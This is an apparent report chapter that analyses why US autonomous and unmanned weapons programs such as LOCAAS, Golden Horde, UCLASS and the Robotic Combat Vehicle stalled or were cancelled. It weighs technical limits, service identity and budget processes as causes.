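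In late 2005 Lockheed tested a LOCAAS with an operator in the loop. It flew more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes, searched an area and reported what it found, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Defense Update described a follow-on design that would send its finds to a commander and wait for permission to attack one of them. Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* lists the program as cancelled but gives no reason.

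Watts's explanation is plausible, but there is little public evidence that the software worked. Lockheed counted five successful flights, one of them with a live warhead. Five successes cannot rule out a failure rate of 45 percent, and the standard that the seeker had to meet was classified. Watts thought LOCAAS a bargain even at $100,000 each, well above the program manager's estimate of $75,000 at the time, but added that this was especially so if the recognition software was "robust and reliable". The demand for a data link looks like prejudice if the software met that description, but like ordinary prudence if nobody had shown that it did. Both motives may have been present, since an officer who disliked the idea of a machine choosing targets would also have wanted more proof than three or five flights could give.

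Watts also cited the Army's cancellation of a similar loitering missile as evidence, but conceded that cost may have contributed. Among the twelve stalled programs, LOCAAS is still the best evidence of a reluctance that technical failure doesn't fully explain. It falls short of proof because nobody outside the program can tell how often the missile would have attacked the wrong target.

### Golden Horde's wrong software

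Golden Horde, the Air Force's later attempt, spread the work over several bombs. AFRL fitted Small Diameter Bombs, which the service already had in quantity, with radios, a processor and a seeker that detects GPS jammers. The bombs shared what they found and divided the targets by rules a mission planner had loaded before takeoff. The software could choose only from an approved list of group behaviors, so AFRL compared the method to a quarterback calling plays.

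In the first test, on December 15, 2020, an F-16 dropped two bombs over Florida. The bombs began communicating with each other and detected a jammer, but the software ranked two other targets higher. AFRL explained that somebody had loaded the wrong software, so the new target locations never reached the navigation system, and both bombs missed their targets and flew to a fail-safe point. The failure was harmless and had nothing to do with recognizing targets. But testing the seeker alone would not have caught it, because the fault lay in the connection between two parts that each worked.

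AFRL fixed the software quickly. It flew four bombs on February 19, 2021, in a test it called successful (AFRL, 2021), and six on May 25 in a final test that it said met all three objectives (AFRL, 2021). Technical failure therefore doesn't explain why the Air Force never bought the bombs.

The Air Force had not been planning to buy them. Even after the first test, AFRL said it did not intend to put the technology into this particular bomb. Breaking Defense's *AFRL’s Golden Horde To Test Swarming Munitions In Digital ‘Colosseum’* reports that in early 2021 AFRL cancelled most of the remaining live tests, including one that would have paired the bombs with decoys, and moved the work to Colosseum, a simulation where companies could try out their own designs. Defense Daily's *No Plans to Add New Vanguards in Short Term, AFRL Commander Says* connects the shift to concern in Congress that Golden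 Horde was too mature for science and technology money.

That June, General Arnold Bunch, who ran the command that develops and buys Air Force weapons, gave another reason. He said the technology worked, but the Air Force still wanted to learn what it would gain from it, and simulations would be cheaper than flying real bombs. "In and of itself, we're not going to make a program of record," he told reporters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Despite Golden Horde Success, USAF Not Ready to Make Technology Program*. In November 2022 another official said Golden Horde would close and pass its lessons to Colosseum and to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a pilotless jet meant to fly with crewed fighters, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. One of those jets has since fired a missile at a simulated target. *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*,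 from the Air Force's acquisition center, AFLCMC, stresses that people kept oversight of weapon release.

Bunch's preference for simulation makes sense because a computer can run 3,000 trials, while Golden Horde's three tests flew 12 bombs. But the results depend on the model's accuracy, and a simulation built from known targets on known ground shares MSTAR's weakness. It may also leave out mistakes such as a ground crew loading the wrong file.

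AFRL called the bombs semi-autonomous because they followed preloaded rules. Under the Pentagon's definitions, that label depends on whether an operator selected the targets, and software can follow rules while selecting targets itself. Breaking Defense described the bombs as choosing their targets independently of the pilot. AFRL's label would be right if the planner had listed the particular targets in advance.

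### Uran-9 and the broken link

The Uran-9, Russia's small robot tank, had a different technical problem. A person aimed and fired its weapons remotely, so it could not fight without its communications link. In April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defense ministry institute, told a conference in St. Petersburg how it had performed in Syria. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) reports that operators lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for as long as an hour and a half.

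The vehicle also had unreliable rollers and suspension springs, and it could fire only when stationary. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* adds that the main gun had six firing delays and one complete failure, and that one optical sensor often gave false signals from objects on the ground and in the air. Bendett, an analyst of the Russian military, qualified the account with "if true", but it came from a defense ministry researcher, who had little reason to invent faults in a Russian weapon.

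Anisimov expected combat robots to remain ineffective for another 10 to 15 years. Until then, the proposal was to use them once, against fixed and well-defended positions, which would avoid the need for a long radio link or a search for a moving enemy. The Russian military accepted the Uran-9 anyway. Military Periscope (2019) reported that the first production batch was nearly complete by January 2019.

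A bad radio link stopped the Uran-9 from doing its job, but it also gave the designers a reason to make the robot more autonomous. The remedies Anisimov suggested included secure communications and much more autonomous navigation. A technical limit such as unreliable radio can therefore push a military toward autonomous weapons instead of holding it back.

### Target recognition in 2026

That pressure is strongest in Ukraine, where both sides jam each other's drones. In mid-2026 CSIS reported that automatic target recognition and navigation aids were routine there. Some drones keep homing on a chosen target after their link fails, which is easier than finding a target because a person has already done the searching. A typical strike by one small drone still takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack.

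The evidence is less clear for weapons that also search for their targets. CSIS states that nobody has fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission alone, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U. But the same paper urges the United States to hurry because Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". These statements can both be true only if Russia is sending out V2Us that attempt whole missions and often fail, and CSIS gives no figures on how often they find the right target. The Cipher Brief calls the results of two other drones with AI targeting, Ukraine's Saker Scout and Russia's Lancet, mixed.

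Recognizing a vehicle in an image, the task that troubled LOCAAS's designers most, has therefore become much easier. Telling friend from enemy remains harder, and Anisimov listed it among the problems that all countries' ground robots shared. Two armies may drive the same Soviet-designed tanks, and a civilian pickup looks like a military one. Scoring can hide this difficulty. The runway test counted a bomb as found even if the software named the wrong type, which is fine for clearing a runway but not for a weapon that must tell one side's vehicles from the other's.

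The war has also made large-scale testing more practical. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, so 3,000 trials is a small fraction of one month's flying. An army at war can collect evidence that LOCAAS's testers could never have afforded. Combat is a poor setting for tests, though, because crews often cannot see what a drone hit after its video cut out, the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys, and failures can harm people near the target.

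In peacetime, someone still has to pay for the testing that shows an autonomous weapon works. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the Pentagon certify such weapons before it awards a contract, so that the military and Congress know where a system can be trusted and where it will probably fail. Identifying those conditions is a more realistic goal than establishing a single failure rate, because a weapon might be safe enough over open desert, or in a search of 5 square kilometers, but not in a town.

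Technical limits held these weapons back as long as their software could not reliably reject objects that were not targets over a wide area, or nobody would pay for enough trials to show that it could. These limits were a restraint only where the military could wait for that proof.

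## Service identity: why the armed jet became a tanker

On July 10, 2013, the Navy's pilotless X-47B landed twice on the aircraft carrier George H. W. Bush, then broke off a third attempt because of a navigation computer fault and diverted to an airfield ashore. The Navy meant to follow it with an armed jet, but in 2016 it gave up that plan and asked for a flying fuel tanker instead. Safety doubts like those that sidelined SWORDS don't explain the change, and neither do doubts about target recognition, because people were to approve the strikes.

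One cultural explanation is that each armed service buys what fits its picture of itself. On this view, the Navy sees naval aviation as pilots flying from ships, so it welcomes a drone that refuels their planes and resists one that does their job.

### Schneider and Macdonald's account

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, and the political scientist Julia Macdonald make the fullest case for this view in their book *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025). They ask why some unmanned weapons did well in the American arsenal while others did not. They count mines, torpedoes, missiles and satellites as unmanned weapons, as well as drones, so much of their evidence doesn't concern weapons that choose their own targets.

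For the book they interviewed people who took part in the decisions and read military doctrine and historical records. New Books Network's *The Rise of Unmanned Warfare*, which introduces an interview with them, calls their method process tracing. This means following a decision step by step to check whether the supposed cause influenced it.

In the Hoover Institution podcast that accompanies the book, they reject two simpler explanations: that better technology produces more unmanned weapons, and that more money does. Both are partly true, but neither explains why the United States bought remote-controlled aircraft instead of long-range missiles, why its mines hardly changed, or why the Air Force, which is run by pilots, adopted drones before the other services.

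Their own answer combines two beliefs with service identity. The first is that new technology changes war in sudden leaps and that whoever adopts it first wins. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's small Office of Net Assessment for decades, taught this idea to officers and scholars, some of whom later held senior posts. The second is that the public abandons a war as American deaths accumulate, which officers of the Vietnam generation learned from experience. Schneider learned it too after joining the Air Force in 2005, but found out years later that research had complicated it by showing that Americans tolerate losses better when they expect to win.

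Service identity is how the members of a service see themselves, how they expect to fight, and what part their own ships, aircraft and vehicles will play. Schneider called it the "number one reason" for buying one technology and not another, at the book's Hoover Institution launch in March 2025. In a review for the Australian Army, also titled *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, Rhodes notes the book's debt to Carl Builder's *The Masks of War* (1989), which had already connected the services' identities to what they buy.

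Beliefs and identities aren't enough to get a weapon bought, so Schneider and Macdonald also look for policy entrepreneurs, people who promote a technology and wait for a crisis that lets them push it through. One was Bernard Schriever, the Air Force general who built up the ballistic missile force after Sputnik, even though the bomber general Curtis LeMay had little enthusiasm for missiles.

The same pattern appeared between the world wars. As budgets fell, the Navy largely closed its mine and torpedo industries and ranked munitions below the aircraft, submarines and carriers it wanted. It then entered the Second World War with a small stock of unreliable torpedoes. Tight budgets forced the Navy to choose, and its identity helps explain why it put munitions last.

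Thomas Ehrhard, an Air Force officer, compared the services' record with drones in a 2000 doctoral dissertation. He thought that pilots' prejudice against drones explained less of that record than people supposed. Intelligence agencies, not the services, had provided a large share of American drone money since 1960, which matters for the story of the Predator.

### From combat jet to tanker

In 1999, the Navy began working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on a pilotless combat aircraft for carriers. Congress supported the goal in the defense act for fiscal 2001, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) recounts. The act also set a goal of having a third of the military's deep-strike aircraft fly without pilots by 2010.

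In 2003 the Pentagon merged the Navy's project with a similar Air Force one to create J-UCAS. It split the program up in its four-yearly strategy review in 2006. The Air Force turned toward a new long-range bomber, while the Navy kept working on a pilotless carrier jet, which led to the X-47B.

The Air Force and the Navy wanted different aircraft. A carrier jet has to be small enough for the deck and strong enough for the landing, and the Air Force needed neither. Schneider, who worked for the Navy after serving in the Air Force, thought the Navy was especially averse to joint projects because its main rivalry is internal, among carriers, surface ships and submarines. That may have made the joint program, J-UCAS, harder to sustain. But the Pentagon's leaders ended J-UCAS while paying for two wars, and they let the Navy's half continue, so the cancellation is weak evidence that either service's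 culture rejected pilotless jets.

The Navy's half had a capable advocate in Robert Work, a retired Marine officer. In 2008 he and Ehrhard published *Range, Persistence, Stealth, and Networking*, a CSBA study that made the case for a pilotless combat jet on carriers. They argued that carrier fighters had too little range and that enemy missiles would force the ships to stay farther out. A pilotless jet could stay in the air for days if tankers refueled it. Work became the Navy's second-ranking civilian in 2009.

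UCLASS, the program for the armed successor, got its first approved requirements in 2011, and a dispute followed over the aircraft's purpose. The Navy moved toward a scout that could circle for many hours and strike lightly defended targets. Senator John McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, wanted a stealthy aircraft that could fly far into defended territory and bomb it, and in March 2015 he urged Defense Secretary Ashton Carter to pursue one. Representative Randy Forbes, who chaired the House subcommittee on sea power, took the same side. The Congressional Research Service's *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements* (2015) found that the requirements had become less demanding over time, which supports part of their complaint.

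A scout that stays away from serious air defenses is cheaper and less risky to build, and it would have given the carrier continuous surveillance that crewed aircraft could not easily sustain. But it would have done little about the Navy's range problem where that problem was worst, against an enemy with good air defenses. It would also have left deep strikes to aviators. We would expect the Navy to write requirements for a scout whether it wanted to protect its pilots' main job or was short of money.

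The Navy dropped both designs in 2016 and restructured the program to build a tanker, which became the MQ-25 Stingray. According to the Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray*, the Navy said it wanted to relieve the F/A-18E/F Super Hornet, the crewed fighter that had been refueling other fighters. Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy MQ-25A Stingray tanker drone anchors future carrier operations* attributes the change to budget pressure and technical risk.

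Macdonald attributed the failure of UCLASS to the Navy's identity, which she called the strongest of any service's and the hardest to change, and to the lack of a champion inside the service. Work's career complicates the second point. By 2016 he was Deputy Secretary of Defense and was promoting autonomy in every service. Ray Mabus, the Secretary of the Navy, had also said in 2015 that the F-35 would almost certainly be the last crewed strike fighter the Navy bought. Schneider and Macdonald could answer that both men were civilians, and that the armed jet had no admiral like Hyman Rickover, who drove the Navy to build nuclear submarines. That would narrow their claim to champions who are officers with allies built up over a career, but the narrower claim is believable.

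Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who moderated the launch, described UCLASS as a "potentially brilliant idea" that the Navy had turned into a refueling robot. He said the Navy had never had a program of record for an armed drone.

### The MQ-25 in 2026

The tanker was supposed to be the easier aircraft. The Navy planned to have it in service by 2024, then by 2026, then by 2027. According to Defense One's *Navy's drone refueler notches first flight* (2026), the latest estimate is February 2029, which would be 13 years after the change of plan. A prototype flew in 2019 and has refueled three types of Navy aircraft, but the first production model did not fly until April 25, 2026.

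The Pentagon estimates the total cost at $19.4 billion, including development, or about $255 million for each of the 76 planned aircraft, according to Legis1's summary of an August 2026 Congressional Research Service report. In September the Navy awarded Boeing a $562 million contract for the first three production aircraft and for parts toward three more, with deliveries to begin in 2029 (Seapower Magazine, *Navy Awards First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray*, 2026). Government auditors have warned that buying aircraft before testing is finished risks further cost increases.

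The Navy has also begun to practice controlling the aircraft from a ship. *MQ-25A Stingray Remotely Controlled from USS Ronald Reagan* (Satam, 2026) reports that operators aboard a carrier in the Pacific used a satellite link to control an MQ-25 flying from Illinois. Using two propeller planes as stand-ins, Boeing has separately tested software that would let a Super Hornet crew command the tanker in flight. In November the MQ-25 had still not been to a carrier, though Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* reported that the program was considering expanded roles for it.

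The delays partly support the technical-risk explanation. If a tanker that stays away from enemy defenses takes this long, a stealthy bomber would probably have taken longer. But several of the causes had nothing to do with flying without a pilot. Boeing's suppliers struggled during the pandemic, its workers went on strike, and the aircraft had quality problems. The same problems might have delayed any new jet, crewed or not.

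The Navy says the MQ-25 will let more Super Hornets "focus on strike missions" and make them last longer. This fits the cultural explanation very well, because the pilotless aircraft got onto the carrier by making the crewed ones more useful. But the Navy also calls it a pathfinder for pilotless carrier aviation. If an armed version follows, the 2016 decision will look more like caution about an unproven technology than a defense of pilots.

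### How the Air Force came to buy the Predator

Service identity did not decide everything. It gave the Air Force at least as much reason as the Navy to oppose drones, yet the Air Force became the main American buyer of armed ones.

The Predator began outside the service. In 1993 the CIA wanted to watch the fighting in Bosnia and satellites were not enough, so it turned to the Gnat, a small drone that preceded the Predator. The CIA's *Intel Officers Bookshelf* draws this account from *Predator*, Richard Whittle's history of the aircraft. General Atomics, the manufacturer, had seen drones at work in Israel and put a good deal of its own money into them before there was much demand from the Pentagon. Schneider thinks the company would probably have failed without the attacks of September 11, 2001.

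The Air Force took over the Predator in the mid-1990s as an unarmed scout. Ronald Fogleman, its chief of staff, had considered arming it, but there was resistance within the services. General John Jumper, a fighter pilot, was one of the officers who overcame that resistance. In 1995 Bosnian Serb forces shot down an American fighter, and the search for its pilot, Scott O'Grady, was long and complicated. Schneider says the episode led Jumper to think of drones as an alternative to sending pilots. The Air Force test-fired a Hellfire missile from a Predator in February 2001, seven months before the September 11 attacks.

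Schneider rejects the popular story that a "fighter mafia" blocked drones, and Ehrhard had reached a similar view. Fighter pilots were among the people buying them. But before September 2001 the armed Predator was still an experiment. In a Hoover Institution podcast episode on the Predator, Macdonald says that James Roche, then Secretary of the Air Force, recalled that a lot of the resistance fell away only "when two buildings fell over".

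The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq then created a job that the Predator did better than any crewed aircraft. It could stay over one place for much of a day and send live video to troops and commanders. It was slow and easy to shoot down, but that did not matter because neither the Taliban nor the insurgents in Iraq could do much against aircraft. Rhodes thinks the book underrates how well the Predator suited these wars. It was not the most advanced system available, but crewed aircraft could not have kept up flights of that length for long.

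In January 2000 the National Security Council told the CIA to find Osama bin Laden. *The Art of Intelligence* (2012), a Washington Times review of a CIA officer's memoir, connects this task to the armed drone. After the invasion of Afghanistan, al-Qaeda's leaders moved into the tribal areas of Pakistan. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, says President George W. Bush turned to drones because Pakistan objected to American fighter planes and ground troops. The CIA had no fighter squadrons, and so no pilots' careers to protect, and its use of armed drones gave the Air Force a competitor.

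Even so, the Air Force bought drones more slowly than its superiors wanted. In April 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates told its officers that getting more surveillance aircraft to the wars had been like pulling teeth, because people were "stuck in old ways of doing business". That June he forced out General Michael Moseley, the Air Force's chief of staff, who had been defending the F-22 fighter, and replaced him with General Norton Schwartz, who had flown special operations aircraft and believed in drones. Macdonald presents this as the removal of a cultural obstacle. But Gates publicly cited the Air Force's mishandling of nuclear weapons and parts, so the dispute over drones was at most one cause.

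Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, remembers daily pressure for more orbits, each of which keeps one drone over an area around the clock. The number of simultaneous orbits reached about 65. Shanahan says the Air Force accepted the work on the understanding that it would not come at the expense of crewed fighters. He says the service was "dragged along a little bit" and had no choice because people were dying.

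The Air Force also used officers trained as pilots to fly its Predators from the ground, and for years they landed the aircraft by hand. The Army let enlisted soldiers operate a close relative, the Gray Eagle, which took off and landed automatically. Part of the difference is that the Gray Eagle came later and could use better equipment. But the Army's experience showed that the job did not require qualified pilots, and the Air Force's identity shaped how much of the flying it automated.

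The Air Force grew reluctant again as the wars wound down. Spending on Predators and Reapers, the Predator's larger successor, stagnated once planners turned to China. The Air Force did not make another armed drone a program of record until the Collaborative Combat Aircraft in fiscal 2024, nearly 20 years after the Reaper. A slow drone with no defenses would not last long over China, which is enough to explain the gap without prejudice against drones, but it is harder to explain why the Air Force took so long to start on a better one.

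### What the critics of the book say

In a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Schneider and Macdonald's *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, the political scientist Wes Hutto finds the causes the book identifies hard to separate. Schneider and Macdonald give the leading role to entrepreneurs who seize the moment, but Hutto thinks the moments matter more, because champions could do little for a technology that did not suit the war of the day. Marshall's followers wanted long-range missiles and networks for a war against a major power, but they got remote-controlled aircraft because the country was fighting insurgents. Schneider and Macdonald themselves call war the "final arbiter" of innovation, so they may not disagree much with Hutto about the Predator. How much identity explains beyond the war itself remains in dispute.

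Robert Coventry, a defense-technology entrepreneur, reviewed *The Hand Behind Unmanned* in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence* (2026). He complains that the book hardly mentions the CIA, though the agency pioneered the use of drones like the Predator. If an organization's identity determines what it adopts, as the book argues, the most promising test is to compare the Air Force with an agency that had a different identity and wanted the same machine, and the book lacks that comparison. The CIA moved early, which fits the theory, but it also had the most urgent need, so the comparison would not be conclusive.

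According to Hutto's account of the book, Schneider and Macdonald argue that pilots bought pilotless aircraft because the Air Force has always been insecure about its independence and so collects missions before another service can. This is plausible. But if service identity explains both why the Navy refused an armed drone and why the Air Force accepted one, a reader needs to know in advance which identity will produce which result, or the theory can fit any outcome.

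At the launch, Schneider predicted that the Air Force would favor drones that do what its fighters do or that a fighter pilot commands. She expected the Marine Corps to be the service most open to large numbers of cheap drones. Marines pride themselves on doing anybody's job better, she said, so a new kind of weapon threatens them less, though their budget comes through the Navy. Horowitz said this matched his experience in the Pentagon. These predictions could turn out to be wrong, which makes them more useful than explanations of past decisions.

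### Cost, range, survivability and the F-35

The explanations that compete with service identity are strongest for the 2016 decision to build a tanker, which an admiral with no preference for piloted aircraft might well have made. A strike aircraft that has to survive in defended airspace needs a stealthy shape and coatings, good sensors and a secure link to its operators. A tanker that waits in safer skies can do without most of that. It also helps solve the range problem by letting the fighters already on the carrier fly farther, and it does not require anyone to decide how a drone will strike when the enemy jams its link.

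The F-35 complicates the explanation based on service identity. Carriers were about to receive the F-35C, a stealthy crewed fighter that would strike defended targets. An armed UCLASS of the kind McCain wanted would have competed with it for the same mission and money, and the 2016 budget plan that created the tanker also made room for more crewed fighters. A budget analyst would say that the F-35 won because the Navy had already committed itself to it. Schneider and Macdonald would ask why the Navy had committed itself to a crewed aircraft. Budget commitments and identity can both explain the outcome, because identity may have influenced the Navy years earlier, when it set the priorities that later looked like fixed costs.

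The case that the Navy turned down the armed jet to protect its pilots rests on a pattern, above all the steady retreat of the requirements from attacking defended targets to scouting and then to refueling. No admiral is on record giving that reason. Tight budgets and repeated engineering problems could also explain the retreat, so the cultural explanation for UCLASS is possible but unproven. The evidence on the Predator is better because Gates, who was in charge, named the obstacle at the time.

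Service culture explains the kinds of weapons the services bought better than the rival explanations do. The Air Force paid for research on automated dogfighting, which Schneider, who worked in a fighter squadron, considers largely an anachronism because fighters now mostly shoot from far beyond sight. The wish for a drone that resembles a fighter explains that choice, while cost and military need do not. According to Horowitz, in early 2025 the Air Force and the Navy both had experimental programs for a cheap long-range cruise missile, but neither had committed to buying one, though budget pressure ought to have favored such a weapon. Schneider expected it to succeed only if it supported the fighters and large ships that the services preferred to buy.

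Culture explains the timing less well. The Air Force's identity was much the same in 2000, 2008 and 2015, while its purchases of armed drones rose from almost nothing to large numbers and then fell again. The war explains that rise and fall, while identity explains why the Air Force needed so much pushing during the war and lost interest soon afterward.

### Pilots and autonomy

Resistance to pilotless aircraft does not imply resistance to autonomous weapons. The Navy, whose identity Macdonald considers the hardest to change, accepted the anti-ship Tomahawk and the Phalanx gun. Neither weapon replaced a pilot or a ship's captain. The Tomahawk extended the reach of surface ships and submarines, and the Phalanx protects the ship it sits on.

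By contrast, the Air Force could accept the Predator partly because a person flew it and fired its missiles, even though it had no cockpit. UCLASS would also have left the decision to strike with people, but it lost its weapons. In these cases the services protected a valued job, and it made little difference whether a machine or a human chose the target.

LOCAAS may be an exception, if Watts was right that its autonomy put senior officers off. Schneider and Macdonald's account suggests another reason: a munition ranks below the aircraft carrying it and is cut first when money is short. Both reasons could have influenced the same officers, but the second would also have counted against a missile with an operator in the loop.

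A service's identity can even favor autonomy when autonomy helps the people the service values. A pilot commanding several drones cannot steer each of them, so the Air Force's preference for drones under a pilot's command gives it a reason to automate more of what they do. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so an underwater drone would need almost complete autonomy, as Schneider notes. That need is a real reason for the Navy's reluctance. She thinks the submarine force would go further if it had another Rickover.

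Service identity held back an armed machine as long as the service chose what to buy and saw the machine as a replacement for the people it valued most. It stopped doing so when a war, a defense secretary or a rival agency took away part of the service's control over what it bought, or when the machine was introduced to help those people.

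## Money and requirements: programs that died as ordinary programs do

A military service has to get any new weapon through the Pentagon's buying process, and many weapons with no robotics in them fail there. Between 1990 and 2010 the Army cancelled 22 of its largest development programs, including a stealthy scout helicopter, a howitzer and a light tank. Armed robots went through the same process, or tried to get into it, so some of them would probably have failed even if no officer had objected to their autonomy.

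### From prototype to program of record

A large American weapon starts with a requirement, a document stating what the weapon must be able to do. In the Army, the command responsible for training and doctrine writes it, the headquarters staff ranks it against other needs, and a council of senior leaders approves it. Requirements for the largest programs then go to the Joint Staff for another round of approval. The U.S. Army's *Army Strong* (2011), usually called the Decker-Wagner review after its chairmen, found that approval took 15 months on average for the largest programs and 22 months for those one size smaller. Approval was slow partly because offices could decline to help write a requirement and then object to it.

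Meanwhile a laboratory or company may be testing a prototype with research money. The next big step is Milestone B, when senior officials approve a program for full engineering development and set the cost, schedule and performance they will hold it to. David Packard, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, reshaped this part of the process in 1969 with a policy of "fly before you buy", which meant proving risky technology before engineering the whole weapon around it. By Milestone B the weapon is normally a program of record. Small production lots come next, then operational tests and full production.

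Buying a weapon typically costs about five times as much as developing it, according to McNicol's (2018) study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs*. A prototype can therefore survive for years on a small budget without anyone agreeing to pay for the finished weapon. MAARS and Golden Horde both performed well in demonstrations, but no service had set aside money to buy them.

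The process is also slow. Major programs now expect to take just over 12 years from start to first usable units, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by GAO, Congress's auditors. The 43 programs that had already delivered took about 11 years on average. GAO expects the 12-year figure to rise because several programs have postponed tests without moving their delivery dates.

A program can fail for many reasons over 12 years. The Army may have asked for too much, or the enemy it planned for may have disappeared. The technology may not be ready, and faster procedures have not solved that problem. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered the Pentagon's five-year fast track between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies. A 12-year program also goes through 12 annual budgets and three presidential elections, and new leaders bring new priorities.

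The Decker-Wagner panel described how these problems make one another worse in what it called the "acquisition death spiral". Planners assume that future budgets will be generous and start more programs than the Army can afford. When the money falls short, they stretch the schedules, which raises costs. They then buy fewer copies, so each copy costs more and the program loses supporters. By the time someone cancels it, the Army may no longer need what it asked for.

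Small risks of cancellation add up over many budgets. If each annual budget carried a 2 percent chance of cancellation (an invented figure), the chance over 12 budgets would be 1 − 0.98^12, or about 22 percent. At 5 percent a year, it would be about 46 percent. A kind of weapon with slightly less support than others each year can therefore end up twice as likely to be canceled, even if nobody ever decided against it.

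### Future Combat Systems and its robots

Future Combat Systems was the largest of the Army's cancelled programs. The Army spent $19.0 billion on it between 2002 and 2009, in 2010 dollars, according to the U.S. Army review. That was 59 percent of the development money the Army lost on the cancelled programs the review tabulated for 1995 to 2009. From 2004 on, more than a third of the Army's development budget went each year to programs it never finished.

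The accounts record a single sum for Future Combat Systems, so they do not show what the armed robots cost or whether the robots were doing better or worse than the rest of the program. The panel counted five cancelled programs within Future Combat Systems: a family of crewed vehicles, a crewed cannon, two sets of drones, and NLOS-LS, a box of guided missiles that could sit unattended until someone fired them.

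The crewed vehicles ended in 2009, while work on the MULE robot vehicle continued until 2011, which is hard to reconcile with a special dislike of robots. The Army had also moved some of the technology into a smaller program for its infantry brigades. In 2011 GAO told Congress that the Army had ended parts of that program in early production because of poor test results, which can stop any kind of equipment.

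### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

The Robotic Combat Vehicle came much closer to production than the Future Combat Systems robots did. Soldiers in crewed armored vehicles were to control it as it scouted ahead and guarded the vehicles' flanks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025), the Army hoped that better AI would eventually let one soldier control several robots, or let the robots act more on their own.

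The requirement kept changing. In 2019 the Army planned light, medium and heavy versions. In 2023 it put off the medium one to concentrate on the light one, and by March 2024 it wanted a single vehicle on a common chassis. The software was also behind. After a test in June 2024, one official said that "industry is nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy". Companies complained that the Army was too attached to its own driving software, the Robotic Technology Kernel. Army officials agreed that the software was not good enough yet but thought it had to be used by soldiers in the field to improve.

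Four teams competed to build the vehicle. In March 2025, Breaking Defense's *Army taps Textron’s Ripsaw M3 for Robotic Combat Vehicle program, sources say* reported that Textron had won. Around the same time, Army leaders put the vehicle on a list of cuts, as part of an exercise to move 8 percent of the budget to higher priorities. The Army never signed the contract. On May 1, Major General Glenn Dean, who ran the Army's ground combat programs, told staff by email that development would stop.

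Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition* quotes an Army official who said that the service still needed robotic combat vehicles but did not want to choose one company "and pay almost $3 million per copy". The Army cut many crewed vehicles in the same round of decisions. It stopped buying Humvees and their newer replacement, reduced production of an armored troop carrier to the minimum, and ended production of the M10 Booker light tank after acquiring more than 80. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll complained that the service had asked for a small tank that it could drop from aircraft and "got a heavy tank". Defense Daily's *Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS, RCV Development, HAC-D Seeks Details On Planned Cuts* reports that the Army also ended development of a helicopter engine and an unarmed drone.

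Senator Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the decision to cancel the robot "a real mistake", according to Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army’s Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle*. But by August the Army was asking companies for a new robot vehicle that cost less than $650,000, under a quarter of the earlier price, according to Breaking Defense's *Army moving out with cheaper Robotic Combat Vehicle competition* (2025). The new vehicle was to carry at least 2,200 pounds, which might include weapons for hitting targets out of sight.

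That December Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, confirmed that the service had dropped the Robotic Technology Kernel. He told Breaking Defense (*Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts*, 2025) that the Army would now look for different companies for different missions, including autonomous strike. It had also rewritten three deals with software firms so that they could put their software on any vehicle. The Army would hardly have planned its next competition this way if its main worry had been armed robots. It had rejected an expensive vehicle with weak software from a single supplier. The officials who gave this explanation were mostly anonymous and were defending a decision, but the Army's later actions match their account.

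### Replicator

Replicator was an attempt to avoid the 12-year process. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, promised to field "multiple thousands" of cheap, expendable autonomous machines within 18 to 24 months to keep pace with China. Some would fly and others would travel on or under water. She gave the job to the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology companies. Three months later, Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that the funding was uncertain and the details vague.

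Several current and former officials suggested to DefenseScoop (2025) that hundreds had arrived by the deadline. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025). If the promised "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, the Pentagon delivered less than half, and possibly much less.

The people who ran Replicator were more positive about it. Maher (2025) interviewed T.S. Allen in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*. Allen had directed the first phase until a few months earlier and said it was on track when he left. Officials told MeriTalk, a trade publication, that thousands more drones were on contract. Other supporters argued that the program's larger purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys such machines. This may be true, but Hicks had announced how many machines the program would field and by when.

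There is little public evidence on why the program fell short. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, cites a Congressional Research Service finding that technical problems persisted and costs remained unclear. Because the numbers are secret, outsiders cannot tell which machines were late, or whether a review of their autonomy delayed any. But a dislike of autonomy among Pentagon leaders is an unlikely cause, because the department's second-ranking official, who can waive senior review in urgent cases, had explicitly asked for autonomous machines.

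The new administration stopped the Robotic Combat Vehicle but kept Replicator. The Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that all of Replicator had moved to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. WJBC, an Illinois radio station summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, says the group has less than two years to deliver.

### How often the Pentagon cancels crewed weapons

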